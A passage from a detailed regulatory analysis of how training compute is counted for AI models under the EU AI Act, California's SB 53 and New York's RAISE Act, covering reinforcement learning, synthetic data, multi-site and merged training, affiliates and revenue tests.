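The Commission does not explain why it excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models, but Erben and colleagues suggest a reason. They argue that even with complete records, nobody could measure how much of the compute used to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, turned into capability in the main model. They would still count the compute used to run a finished auxiliary model, and would also count its training compute where the two models train each other. The Commission's exclusion covers only training, so the compute used to run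 a reward model presumably falls under the general rule.

This exclusion can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, notes that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A developer that spends 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on a reward model and 9.2 × 10^24 on everything else can report 9.2 × 10^24 under a plain reading of the rule. More doubtfully, a developer could train its main model to grade answers and call this reward-model training, since the Commission excludes auxiliary models even when the auxiliary model is the same as the main one. But grading practice changes the main model's own parameters, and the annex includes "any compute directly contributing to parameter updates". The inclusion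 probably takes precedence over the exclusion, though the Commission has not said so.

A developer can legitimately deduct recomputation from its compute total, but it could deduct the same work twice. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. To save memory, developers often discard the activations and recalculate them. If a developer recomputes all of them once, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a quarter of the work is recomputation. A cluster that performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations would then have a countable total of 9 × 10^24.

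Whether the developer has to subtract recomputation depends on how it measured utilisation. One common measure, model FLOP utilisation, compares the number of tokens the chips process per second with the maximum possible for the model's design. Recomputation reduces the number of tokens processed per second, so it already lowers this figure. A developer that enters model FLOP utilisation in the Commission's hardware formula and then deducts a quarter for recomputation has subtracted the same operations twice.

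### Samples generated during reinforcement learning

The parameter updates in reinforcement learning clearly count. The annex does not mention the attempts at tasks that the model generates for scoring.

The better reading is that the compute used to generate samples during reinforcement learning counts too. The samples are synthetic data that the model learns from and the developer does not publish, so both the general rule and the rule on private data apply. A developer could object that reinforcement learning uses its samples immediately and never builds a dataset, or that scoring a model's attempts at tasks is just an evaluation. The second objection fails because the scores are used to change the model. Erben and colleagues reach the same result by a different test. They would count any computation whose output depends on the current state of the model in training, because no other project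 could reuse that output.

The experts cite the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system that learned only by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the compute used for parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the total.

The gap is usually smaller for language models. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which uses two of the six operations per parameter that training needs. If a developer trains once on every attempt, generating the attempts adds a third to the compute used for the updates. Generation can take more compute than training if the developer keeps only a few attempts. In the Commission's example, where ten of 100 samples are selected, generation takes 100 × 2 = 200 units and training takes 10 × 6 = 60.

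Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 9 × 10^23 on updates during reinforcement learning, and trains on one in ten of the model's attempts. Generating all the attempts takes another 3 × 10^24.

| What the developer counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and updates only | 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Pre-training, updates and all attempts | 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP |

How often this will matter depends on the share of compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning, and little public data exists on that. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90–99% of the total when the EU drafted the Act. It guesses that the additional reasoning training for OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, used less than 10% as much compute as the pre-training of its base model. It puts the figure at one-fifth for R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning.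 Epoch also estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, reasoning training that used 10% as much compute as pre-training would catch up within half a year, after which the supply of chips would slow the growth. Reinforcement learning may therefore already account for a large part of the total in the newest models, but these figures are not enough to confirm it.

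Generating private data before pre-training can take just as much compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch estimates this at about 25% of the pre-training compute budget and calls it an extreme case. The data came from a stronger model, GPT-4o. A developer that buys data from another company's model must count this compute too, but it cannot see the other company's chips or parameters, so it has to guess. Epoch's estimates of training compute leave out synthetic data, so outsiders who rely on them could overlook a model that passes 10^25 only when compute is counted the EU's way.

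### The narrow and the wide measure

The annex defines training compute in two ways. Providers count the cumulative total, including everything in the table above, for a model that poses systemic risk, but only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates for other models.

This could be misread as circular. A developer could argue that its model is ordinary, so the narrow count applies, and that the narrow count gives 8.9 × 10^24, so the model is ordinary. The European Commission prevented this by also applying the wide count "for the purpose of assessing whether" a model poses systemic risk. A provider must therefore always start with the wide count. The narrow count matters only if the model turns out not to pose systemic risk, and then mainly for the lower threshold of 10^23.

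That leaves some room for avoidance at the lower tier. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP for a small language model's parameter updates and another 7 × 10^22 to generate private training data. The total is 1.5 × 10^23, but only the parameter updates count, so the model falls below the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. The rules would still apply to the developer if the model were broadly capable.

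### Utilisation and the 30% margin

Even with an agreed list of what counts, a developer has to calculate a total from its records. At full utilisation, 5,000 chips running for 45 days (3.888 million seconds) at the Commission's H100 speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second would perform 1.92 × 10^25 operations. The developer would have to notify if utilisation were above about 52%, where the total reaches the 10^25 threshold. The total is 9.6 × 10^24 at 50% utilisation and 1.06 × 10^25 at 55%.

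According to Erben and colleagues, language model training typically reaches between 20% and 60% of peak speed. For this cluster, that range gives between 3.8 × 10^24 and 1.15 × 10^25 operations. A developer can easily defend an estimate of 50% if it has no measurements yet, but not if it has measured 55%.

The peak speed also needs checking. The figure of 989 × 10^12 operations per second is for 16-bit numbers, and chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Every operation counts the same, so an 8-bit run on this cluster at 50% utilisation comes to about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. A developer that enters the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run halves its total, which is either a mistake or a false report.

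The experts also compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the hardware method gives 1.2 × 10^25 and the architecture method gives 8.6 × 10^24, a provider that is free to choose has an incentive to use the second. The experts proposed that providers report both figures and use their geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together), which here is about 1.02 × 10^25. The Commission did not adopt this proposal.

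It relies instead on the 30% margin, which allows a developer to report 8.0 × 10^24 when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25. A model with an honest estimate of about 7.7 × 10^24 or more could therefore be over the threshold.

The margin covers only honest error, so a provider whose best estimate is 1.04 × 10^25 must still notify. The duty is less clear when an honest estimate is slightly below the threshold, because the European Commission expects notice when a provider can foresee that a model is "reasonably likely" to reach 10^25. If the best estimate is 9.5 × 10^24, errors are as likely to be high as low, and the largest error to expect is about 30% (two standard deviations), the chance that the true total exceeds 10^25 is a little over one in three. Whether that counts as "reasonably likely" is an open question, but a cautious lawyer would advise notifying.

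The Commission justifies the margin by pointing to estimates that providers make before training ends, but it allows the same margin afterwards, when the provider has complete logs and could estimate much more accurately. Erben and colleagues accept errors of this size because compute thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by factors of ten. They would even let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. That is reasonable for finding the largest models, but the threshold also decides whether a developer has to notify. If a developer could leave 20% out of its count, its model could reach 1.25 × 10^25 before the developer had to notify.

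### Contesting a classification

A provider that accepts the compute count can still dispute the resulting classification by sending arguments with its notice under Article 52(2) of the AI Act. The usual argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission advises providers to support their benchmark results with details such as the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools.

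The provider bears a heavy burden of proof, because its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice, and also considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. As the best models improve, the provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance each year of rebutting the presumption. In 2025, Erben and colleagues already thought the threshold caught older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and they recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP.

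If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it first sends a draft decision. The provider can see the Commission's file and respond, and the final decision must give reasons. A rejection confirms that the heavier duties applied from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only on the day the provider learns of the decision, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

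The duties continue while the Commission considers an objection because the classification does not depend on its decision. The law classifies a model as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes it has them once its compute total passes the threshold. If an objection suspended the duties, any provider could postpone its risk assessments by filing a weak one.

This procedure is of little use to a developer that disputes how compute is counted. If the developer believes that reinforcement-learning samples do not count and that its total is 8.9 × 10^24, it has no reason to send a notice, and so no notice in which to make its argument. It can ask the AI Office informally or stay silent. If it stays silent and the Commission later finds that the total was 1.19 × 10^25, the Commission can designate the model for failure to notify and fine the provider. The duties then apply retroactively.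 If the Commission instead designates a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### California, New York and the industry's proposal

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the compute count "shall include" computing for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The law has no annex and gives no guidance on synthetic data, discarded samples, reward models, estimation methods or margins of error.

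California's count may be wider than Europe's in some places. "Computing for" reinforcement learning naturally includes generating the attempts, and could include training the reward model, which the Commission leaves out. California's text does not exclude recomputation either. The largest gap is synthetic data for pre-training. A developer can argue that this data is generated before the training run and so is not part of it. The counterargument is that "include" does not make the list complete, and that a model can hardly be trained without its data.

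Consider a model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 2.5 × 10^25 for generating private data and 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, or 8.5 × 10^25 without the data generation. In Europe the developer must notify either way, because both figures are far above the 10^25 threshold. In California, where the threshold is 10^26, its status as a frontier developer depends on whether data generation counts, and no official guidance settles that. New York's RAISE Act also has no annex explaining how to count compute.

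An industry standard could fill part of the gap. California's Department of Technology must consider widely accepted national and international standards when it recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, although only the legislature can make those changes. Erben and colleagues found no standardised method for counting compute that works across different kinds of model and training. The closest industry candidate is *Measuring Training Compute*, a set of principles from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers. Like the Commission, the Forum counts all operations equally whatever their precision and leaves out recomputation. It also explicitly excludes discarded versions and branches.

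The Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5% combined. This limit is stricter than the Commission's 30%, but it covers small operations that a developer leaves out of its formula, while the Commission's covers error in the whole estimate. A developer that left out 4% of its operations and reported 9.8 × 10^24 would have used 1.02 × 10^25. The Forum would also have developers report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months.

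Its principles do not mention synthetic data or reward models. If California adopted them unchanged, the developer with the 2.5 × 10^25 operations of private data would have no clearer answer than it has now. The developer that trained three candidates and released the best would have a written rule in its favour.

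## Dividing one training run among clusters, clouds or companies

A developer has to know which workloads belong together before adding up their compute. Suppose it plans three workloads of 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, in data centres in Texas, Ohio and Norway. Each is half the EU threshold, and together they total 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The three sites might train a single model together, or they might train three models whose parameters the developer then averages into one. They might also train three unrelated models, such as a coding model, a video generator and a speech translator.

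There are four plausible tests for whether these workloads form a single training run. The table shows how many runs each would find.

| What the workloads must share | One model trained at three sites | Three models, later merged | Three unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| An owner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A plan | 1 | 1 if the developer planned the merger, otherwise 3 | 3 |
| An effect on the same final parameters | 1 | 1 | 3 |

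A test based on location or ownership gives the same answer in every case, so it cannot distinguish one large model from several small ones. A location test would count the work at each site separately and miss the large model. An ownership test would add up all of a company's training, so the company would have to notify the regulator about a translation model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations because it also trains a video model. A test based on a shared plan works better, but a company may budget for its whole research programme in one plan, or may decide to merge models only after training them. Counting the computation that affects a model's final parameters gives the sensible answer each time.

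The European Commission reaches the same result without defining a training run. Its guidelines count the compute that contributed to the finished model's capabilities. All three sites updated the parameters of the single model, so its total is 1.5 × 10^25. Under a specific rule for models made by merging or averaging weights (another word for parameters), the compute used to train the weights that were combined counts, so the merged model's total is also 1.5 × 10^25. The unrelated models contributed nothing to each other, so each stays at 5 × 10^24 and needs no notice.

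The developer must notify once it plans a merger that takes the total past 10^25, whether it makes that plan before training or after the three models are finished.

### Why place is a poor test

Developers usually spread a run across many chips through data parallelism. They make several copies of the model, train each on a different part of the data, and regularly synchronise the copies so that each benefits from the others' training. This used to require very fast connections inside one cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer algorithms that often reduce the communication by a factor of as much as 500, which could make ordinary internet connections fast enough.

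Electricity supply gives developers a reason to train one model at several sites. The largest runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which is hard to obtain in one location. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre, while xAI trained Grok 3 at a single site. A test that counted the training at each site as a separate run would therefore treat Grok 3 as one run and GPT-4.5 as several, for reasons unrelated to either model's capabilities.

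The start-up Prime Intellect went further with INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that it trained on chips on different continents. The copies synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and between synchronisations they were, strictly speaking, different models. Three copies that synchronise after every step are in effect one model, while three that synchronise only once, on the last day, are separate models that the developer has merged. There is no obvious dividing line between these cases, but the Commission does not need one because it counts both in the same way.

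If each of the three sites has 10,000 H100 chips running at 50% of peak speed, each needs 11.7 days to perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Together they take the model past 10^25 after 7.8 days, when each site has done 3.3 × 10^24. No single data centre performs enough computation to reach the threshold, but the developer knows the total.

Using several sites can also distort an honest estimate. For a mixture of chips, the European Commission suggests multiplying a weighted average of their peak speeds by an average utilisation. Suppose one site has 10,000 H100s at 50% utilisation and another has 10,000 older A100s, which the Commission rates at 300 trillion FLOP per second, at 30%. Calculating each site separately and adding the results gives 5.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Using the average speed and an average utilisation of 40% gives 5.2 × 10^18, which is about 12% too low because the faster chips were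 also busier. A true total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be estimated as 9.7 × 10^24. The error is within the Commission's 30% margin, but a developer that has the figures for each site has no good reason to average them.

Where a model is trained does affect whether a state's law applies. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the RAISE Act covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in New York. Under that wording, the Act would cover a frontier model trained across three data centres if one of them were in Buffalo, even if the developer never offered the model to New Yorkers. The EU's rules instead depend on whether the provider places the model on the Union market, wherever it did the training.

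### Merged models and models that work side by side

Merging copies of a model can require a developer to count compute that it could otherwise leave out. The developer in the earlier example used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a checkpoint and another 2 × 10^24 on each of three copies. If it released only the best copy, it could argue for a total of 7 × 10^24. If it averages the three copies instead, all of them contribute weights and the total is 1.1 × 10^25, even though the chips did the same work.

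The developer should count the shared checkpoint only once. Adding up the full history of each copy would give 2.1 × 10^25 operations, but the chips performed the first 5 × 10^24 once. The Commission does not state this explicitly, though any other reading would count operations that never took place. The same rule applies to the common practice of averaging several checkpoints from one run, which adds almost nothing to the total.

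On a literal reading, the rule on merging also covers weights that the provider did not train itself. A developer that averages its own model, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, with two downloaded models that each used the same amount of compute would reach 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It may have to guess the compute used for the downloaded models. The Commission has separate rules for companies that modify someone else's model, and does not say how they fit together with this one.

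A developer can also keep three models separate and write a program that sends each question to the most suitable one. Customers see a single product, but the developer has not combined the models' weights, so each model's total remains 5 × 10^24. If the developer instead joins the three networks into one and trains them to share the work, it has integrated existing weights, and the total is at least 1.5 × 10^25. The guidelines on general-purpose models contain no test for when several networks become one model.

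The Commission has proposed such a test for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, which face stricter rules under the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines would treat several systems as one if they serve a combined purpose, and would assess split architectures as a whole to prevent circumvention. The draft concerns systems, not models, so it does not change anyone's compute total. A program that directs questions to different models is not necessarily a way to avoid the threshold, since sending easy questions to a small model saves money. It is suspicious if the developer would have trained one large model had there been no threshold.

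California's wording is harder to apply to mergers. Suppose the three models took 5 × 10^25 operations each, for a total of 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the state's threshold of 10^26. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the count includes "the original training run" and any later modifications. If one developer trains a single model at three sites, that is plainly one original run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but a merged model has three original runs. Its developer could argue that it took one model and modified it by averaging in the others. Averaging needs hardly any computation, so the total would be about 5 × 10^25. The better reading, as with synthetic data, is that the law's list of what counts is not complete, and that the merged model "was trained using" all 1.5 × 10^26 operations. But SB 53 does not mention merging, so a court would have to decide.

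### What "compute structuring" means

Writers on AI governance use the term compute structuring for a practice that resembles splitting cash deposits to avoid reporting requirements. Kryś and colleagues describe how someone could evade oversight by dividing a training run into smaller workloads and running them in parallel with different cloud companies. They think low-communication algorithms have made this much more feasible, but are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it.

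Under the laws now in force, dividing a training run does not change the duty to declare the model. That duty falls on the developer, who knows about all the workloads, and the model's total compute is the same whether the developer rents from one cloud company or five. A developer that divides a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP among three clouds and files no notice in Europe is concealing the run rather than exploiting the rule's definitions.

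The division would matter more under a law that gave duties to cloud companies. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to evaluate whether a customer intended to use their machines to train a covered model, with penalties starting at $50,000, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). An operator hosting a third of a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have seen only 5 × 10^25 on its own machines and would have relied on the customer for information about the rest. Kryś and colleagues conclude that detecting parallel workloads would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information.

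### Contractors, subsidiaries and consortia

Three companies could also perform one workload each. In the EU this does not change the total, because compute is counted per model, and it only raises the question of who must file the notice. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. In one of the European Commission's examples, company A has company B develop a model on its behalf and places it on the market, which makes A the provider. A company that hires three contractors to do 5 × 10^24 FLOP each for one model therefore has a total of 1.5 × 10^25, even if it owns no chips.

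The words "on behalf of" also determine how later training is counted. Any further development by the provider or on its behalf after the large pre-training run belongs to the same model. If an independent company does the work, the Commission treats that company as a modifier, under separate rules. Suppose company A pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and company B adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. If B works for A, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and A must notify. If B is independent, A's model stays at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission would normally start to treat B as a provider if it used a third of A's compute, and B is just under that level, so neither company has to notify.

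The Commission decides case by case whether a modifier is independent. An important factor is who controls the model's weights, and the Commission does not mention who owns the companies. Two subsidiaries of one group could therefore claim to be separate actors, but the claim is weak if the parent directs the work and decides what happens to the weights. It would be weaker still if the group had created the second subsidiary just before total training compute reached 10^25 FLOP, because EU courts look for such collusion when deciding whether an arrangement is artificial.

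SB 53 defines an "affiliate" as a person who controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. In AGORA's text of the law, the term matters only for the revenue test. The test for a frontier developer counts the computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use" and does not mention affiliates, so it does not expressly combine the compute of affiliated companies.

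If one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the model is a frontier model, because California counts both stages and the total is 1.05 × 10^26. But neither subsidiary has used more than 10^26 operations itself, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer.

A regulator would have good answers to this. The parent planned both stages, so it arguably initiated the training and intended to use the whole amount through companies it controls. The second subsidiary built on the first one's operations and could be said to have used them. But both answers stretch the wording, and a sentence about affiliates in the definition of a frontier developer would have made that unnecessary. California's law also has no equivalent of the EU's "on behalf of". If a company hires a contractor to train its model, the contractor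 has trained the model and the customer has initiated the training, so both may be frontier developers.

New York's RAISE Act defines a "person" to include partnerships, joint ventures, syndicates and, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, any "group of persons acting in concert". Two subsidiaries that train one model together easily fit that description, as do three unrelated companies with a joint project. SB 53 does not define "person".

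For consortia, the European Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. This works if someone coordinates. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised training" for projects in which volunteers contribute their own chips and no central body is in charge, and note that no project had fully achieved this by mid-2025. If one did, no participant would be the obvious provider. The projects' models were also far too small for this to matter yet. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than four times as many as the Commission's 600-million-parameter example used.

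The laws also differ in how they treat public bodies and universities. The EU's definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies, while the list in New York's definition of a "person" ends with nongovernmental organisations and groups. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, but California has no such exemption. If an exempt university trained a model together with a company that wanted to sell it, the company could not easily rely on the university's exemption, since the two would be acting in concert.

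### Tests based on revenue and spending

Like California, New York uses a $500 million revenue test, which includes affiliates' revenue, to decide which developers have the heavier duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the definitions in the Illinois law as materially identical to those in the other two states. California's law has applied since January 2026, a year before New York's. In Illinois, the duty to publish a safety framework begins in January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

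The definition covers revenue of every kind. A supermarket chain that sells $600 million worth of groceries and trains one frontier model is a large frontier developer. A company making heavy losses can also qualify because the test uses gross revenue, but money from investors is not revenue.

A start-up might have raised $4 billion, spent $600 million of it on computing for a model of 3 × 10^26 operations, and earned $20 million last year. In California it would have only the lighter duties, which include reporting critical safety incidents and publishing the basic transparency report. In New York it also would not have to file the disclosure statement about its owners, which Cooley lists as a duty of large frontier developers only. Its model may be more powerful than those of competitors that have the full set of duties.

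The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 would have covered the start-up. It applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train, or one distilled from another frontier model. The March 2026 amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The table applies both tests to four hypothetical companies that have each trained one model with more than 10^26 operations.

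| Developer | Revenue last year, with affiliates | Compute spending on the model | Original RAISE Act | Current revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with wealthy investors | $20 million | $600 million | Covered | Not large |
| Retail group training its first model | $30 billion | $90 million | Not covered | Large |
| New subsidiary of that group | $30 billion | $300 million | Covered | Large |
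| Joint venture of three retailers, none in control | None | $300 million | Covered | Not large |

The joint venture is the most promising arrangement for a company that wants to avoid the revenue test. Its three owners may each have $30 billion in revenue, but none of it counts unless one of them controls the venture. If one partner held 51%, the venture would count as a large developer. SB 53 does not define control, so a partner with a minority stake and a contractual right to direct the training might also count as controlling it. In New York, a regulator could also argue that the partners are a group acting in concert, which would make their revenue count.

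The result of a spending test depends on the price of computing. At 50% utilisation, an H100 cluster needs about 56 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost $112 million at $2 per chip-hour and $84 million at $1.50. The same model could therefore have been inside or outside the original RAISE Act depending on the price of chip-hours that year. As computing became cheaper, more models above 10^26 operations would have fallen outside the law. A revenue test avoids this problem, and the figure is already in the company's accounts.

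The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase in SB 53's revenue threshold, from $100 million to $500 million, among the changes that lawmakers made to the bill to answer opponents' concerns. A developer with revenue of $200 million would have been large under the earlier threshold. One of the law's stated aims is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That describes the $200 million company if its models lag the leaders, but not a start-up that has just spent $600 million on one model. The Department of Technology could raise this in its yearly recommendations, which must consider whether the definition of a large frontier developer reaches "well-resourced" developers, because a start-up can be well resourced through its investors' money.

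## Continued training by the same developer, and when a model counts as new

A developer can also split its training over time. Suppose it trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, saves a checkpoint, and later continues from that checkpoint with another 3 × 10^24. If a rule compared each run with the EU threshold separately, the developer would have nothing to declare, although the finished model took 1.1 × 10^25. It could repeat this without limit. For example, ten runs of 9 × 10^24, each starting where the previous one stopped, would produce a model trained with 9 × 10^25.

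### The gap in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order applied to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Because this wording refers to the model rather than a single training run, a court might have counted all the compute used to train it. But the order had no rule on fine-tuning, and Pistillo and Villalobos thought it unclear whether fine-tuning compute counted. In their hypothetical, a developer could have trained a new model from scratch above the threshold and reported it, or continued training an existing model on general-purpose data with less than 10^26 additional operations and argued that neither stage passed the threshold. The Commerce Department could have settled the question when it defined the order's technical conditions, but the order was revoked first.

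California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed fine-tuning, but apparently only of models already above 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created another covered model. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then added 5 × 10^25 could have argued that the bill did not apply, because it had not fine-tuned a covered model.

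Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They based the figure on published measurements of how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. By that relationship, reducing the error by 2%, about the smallest change they could reliably distinguish from noise, takes 14.4% more compute. Under this proposal, a model could still slightly exceed a threshold of 10^26 operations through uncounted fine-tuning. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could receive another 1.3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26, but no model could exceed 1.15 × 10^26 this way.

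They preferred this to counting everything because fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and regulators could not track it all. That argument is now weaker for reasoning models, because Epoch AI estimates that the share for R1-Zero was one-fifth. The 15% line is also a rough guide to capability. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that drastically improved a language model's performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

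### How the EU and California add the stages together

The European Commission closed this gap by defining a model broadly. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and the provider's later work on the model, before or after release, continues that lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models". The developer with the checkpoint therefore has one model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even if it sells the result under a new name.

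California's SB 53 reaches the same result in a different way. In AGORA's copy of the text, a model's compute includes the original training run and changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The earlier compute counts even if the result is a different model from the one the developer started with. The preceding model does not have to be a frontier model, so SB 53 does not have SB 1047's gap. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations and then another 3 × 10^25 counts as 1.1 × 10^26.

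The EU has a similar safeguard for training done in successive stages. If a provider persuaded a court that its retrained model was new, the Commission's rule on pre-existing weights would still add the compute used to produce the checkpoint that model started from, so calling the model new would not lower the count.

One of the AI Act's recitals describes the compute to count as work done "prior to deployment". A developer could release its model at 8 × 10^24, add 3 × 10^24 afterwards, and claim that the second stage came too late to count. The Commission could reply that the updated version is not deployed while it is still being trained, but the lifecycle rule weakens that reply, because if the update is the same model, the developer has already deployed it. The Commission would probably still win, because the article that sets the threshold refers simply to the cumulative computation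 used for the model's training, and the guidelines call for providers to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle, including after release.

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations, then fine-tunes it ten times using 3 × 10^23 each time, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The developer could argue that "material" applies to the whole list and that each round was immaterial. The more natural reading is that "any" fine-tuning counts and that "material" limits only other kinds of change.

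### When the notice falls due

This developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from its estimate before pre-training if it planned both stages, and otherwise from its later decision to continue. Many plans fall between these cases. A developer might reserve chips for a second stage that it will run only if the model misses a performance target. If the developer's last three models all missed their targets, the second stage looks "reasonably likely", which is enough to require notification.

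The second stage of training can be shorter than the two-week notice period. The cluster of 20,000 H100 chips from the earlier examples would perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half days, and the model's total would pass 10^25 after a little over two days. A developer could decide to do the extra training, complete it and release the model within the two weeks. But two weeks is the longest a developer may take to give notice, and it does not postpone the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

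### Two models from one checkpoint

Suppose the developer uses its 8 × 10^24 FLOP checkpoint twice. It trains one copy for programming and another for conversation, using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for each, and sells both. Each of these sibling models took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the developer used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

The argument for counting the siblings separately starts with the Act, which refers to the computation used for a model's own training. The Commission's general rule counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the training on programming contributed nothing to the conversation model. The rule on pre-existing weights adds only the shared checkpoint's compute to each sibling's total.

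The argument for counting the siblings together is the lifecycle rule, under which development after the large pre-training run does not create a new model. The provider developed both siblings after one such run, so a literal reading makes them a single model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The table applies both methods to this family and two others.

| Family | Counted separately | Counted together |
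|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint of 8 × 10^24, two siblings with 1.5 × 10^24 each | 9.5 × 10^24 each, no notice | 1.1 × 10^25, one notice |
| Checkpoint of 8 × 10^24, fourteen siblings with 1.5 × 10^23 each | 8.15 × 10^24 each, no notice | 1.01 × 10^25, one notice |
| Checkpoint of 3 × 10^25, two siblings with 1.5 × 10^24 each | 3.15 × 10^25 each, two notices | 3.3 × 10^25, one notice |

Separate counting is the better way to apply the threshold. The threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability, and no customer can use a model with the capability expected from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Under joint counting, the developer of the fourteen siblings would have to notify because it sells many variants, even though each had less than 2% more training than the checkpoint. But the guidelines do not mention siblings and define "model" broadly, so a developer that counts separately is relying on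 a reading the Commission might reject. It can ask the AI Office first.

Splitting the later training between siblings has a drawback, because each gets only half of it. A developer that did this only to stay under the threshold would release two models with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP each instead of one with 1.1 × 10^25. Routing each question to the better sibling would make up for some of this, but merging their weights would bring the count back to 1.1 × 10^25.

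The same question arises in California if every number is ten times larger. SB 53 counts later training that the developer applies to a preceding model. Read literally, this could mean counting both rounds together, since this developer applied both to the same checkpoint. That argument is weak, because the count determines whether one particular model "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations.

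Published model families suggest that counting siblings together has only recently started to matter. Pistillo and Villalobos examine three older families: Bloomz and Flan, fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Minerva, fine-tuned on mathematics. In all three, fine-tuning took less than 10% as much compute as the original training. At 10%, a checkpoint trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and two siblings made from it total 9.6 × 10^24, still below the threshold. At the one-fifth estimated for R1-Zero, the family totals 1.12 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, while each sibling alone stays below it at 9.6 × 10^24.

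### When a much-changed model still counts as the old one

The lifecycle rule stops developers from resetting the count, but it also means that a model can change almost completely and legally remain the same model. This often matters little for a model already above the threshold, because its provider must continuously assess systemic risk and keep the documentation up to date, even when a major upgrade requires no new notice.

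It matters more for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines add that this "covers such models throughout their entire lifecycle".

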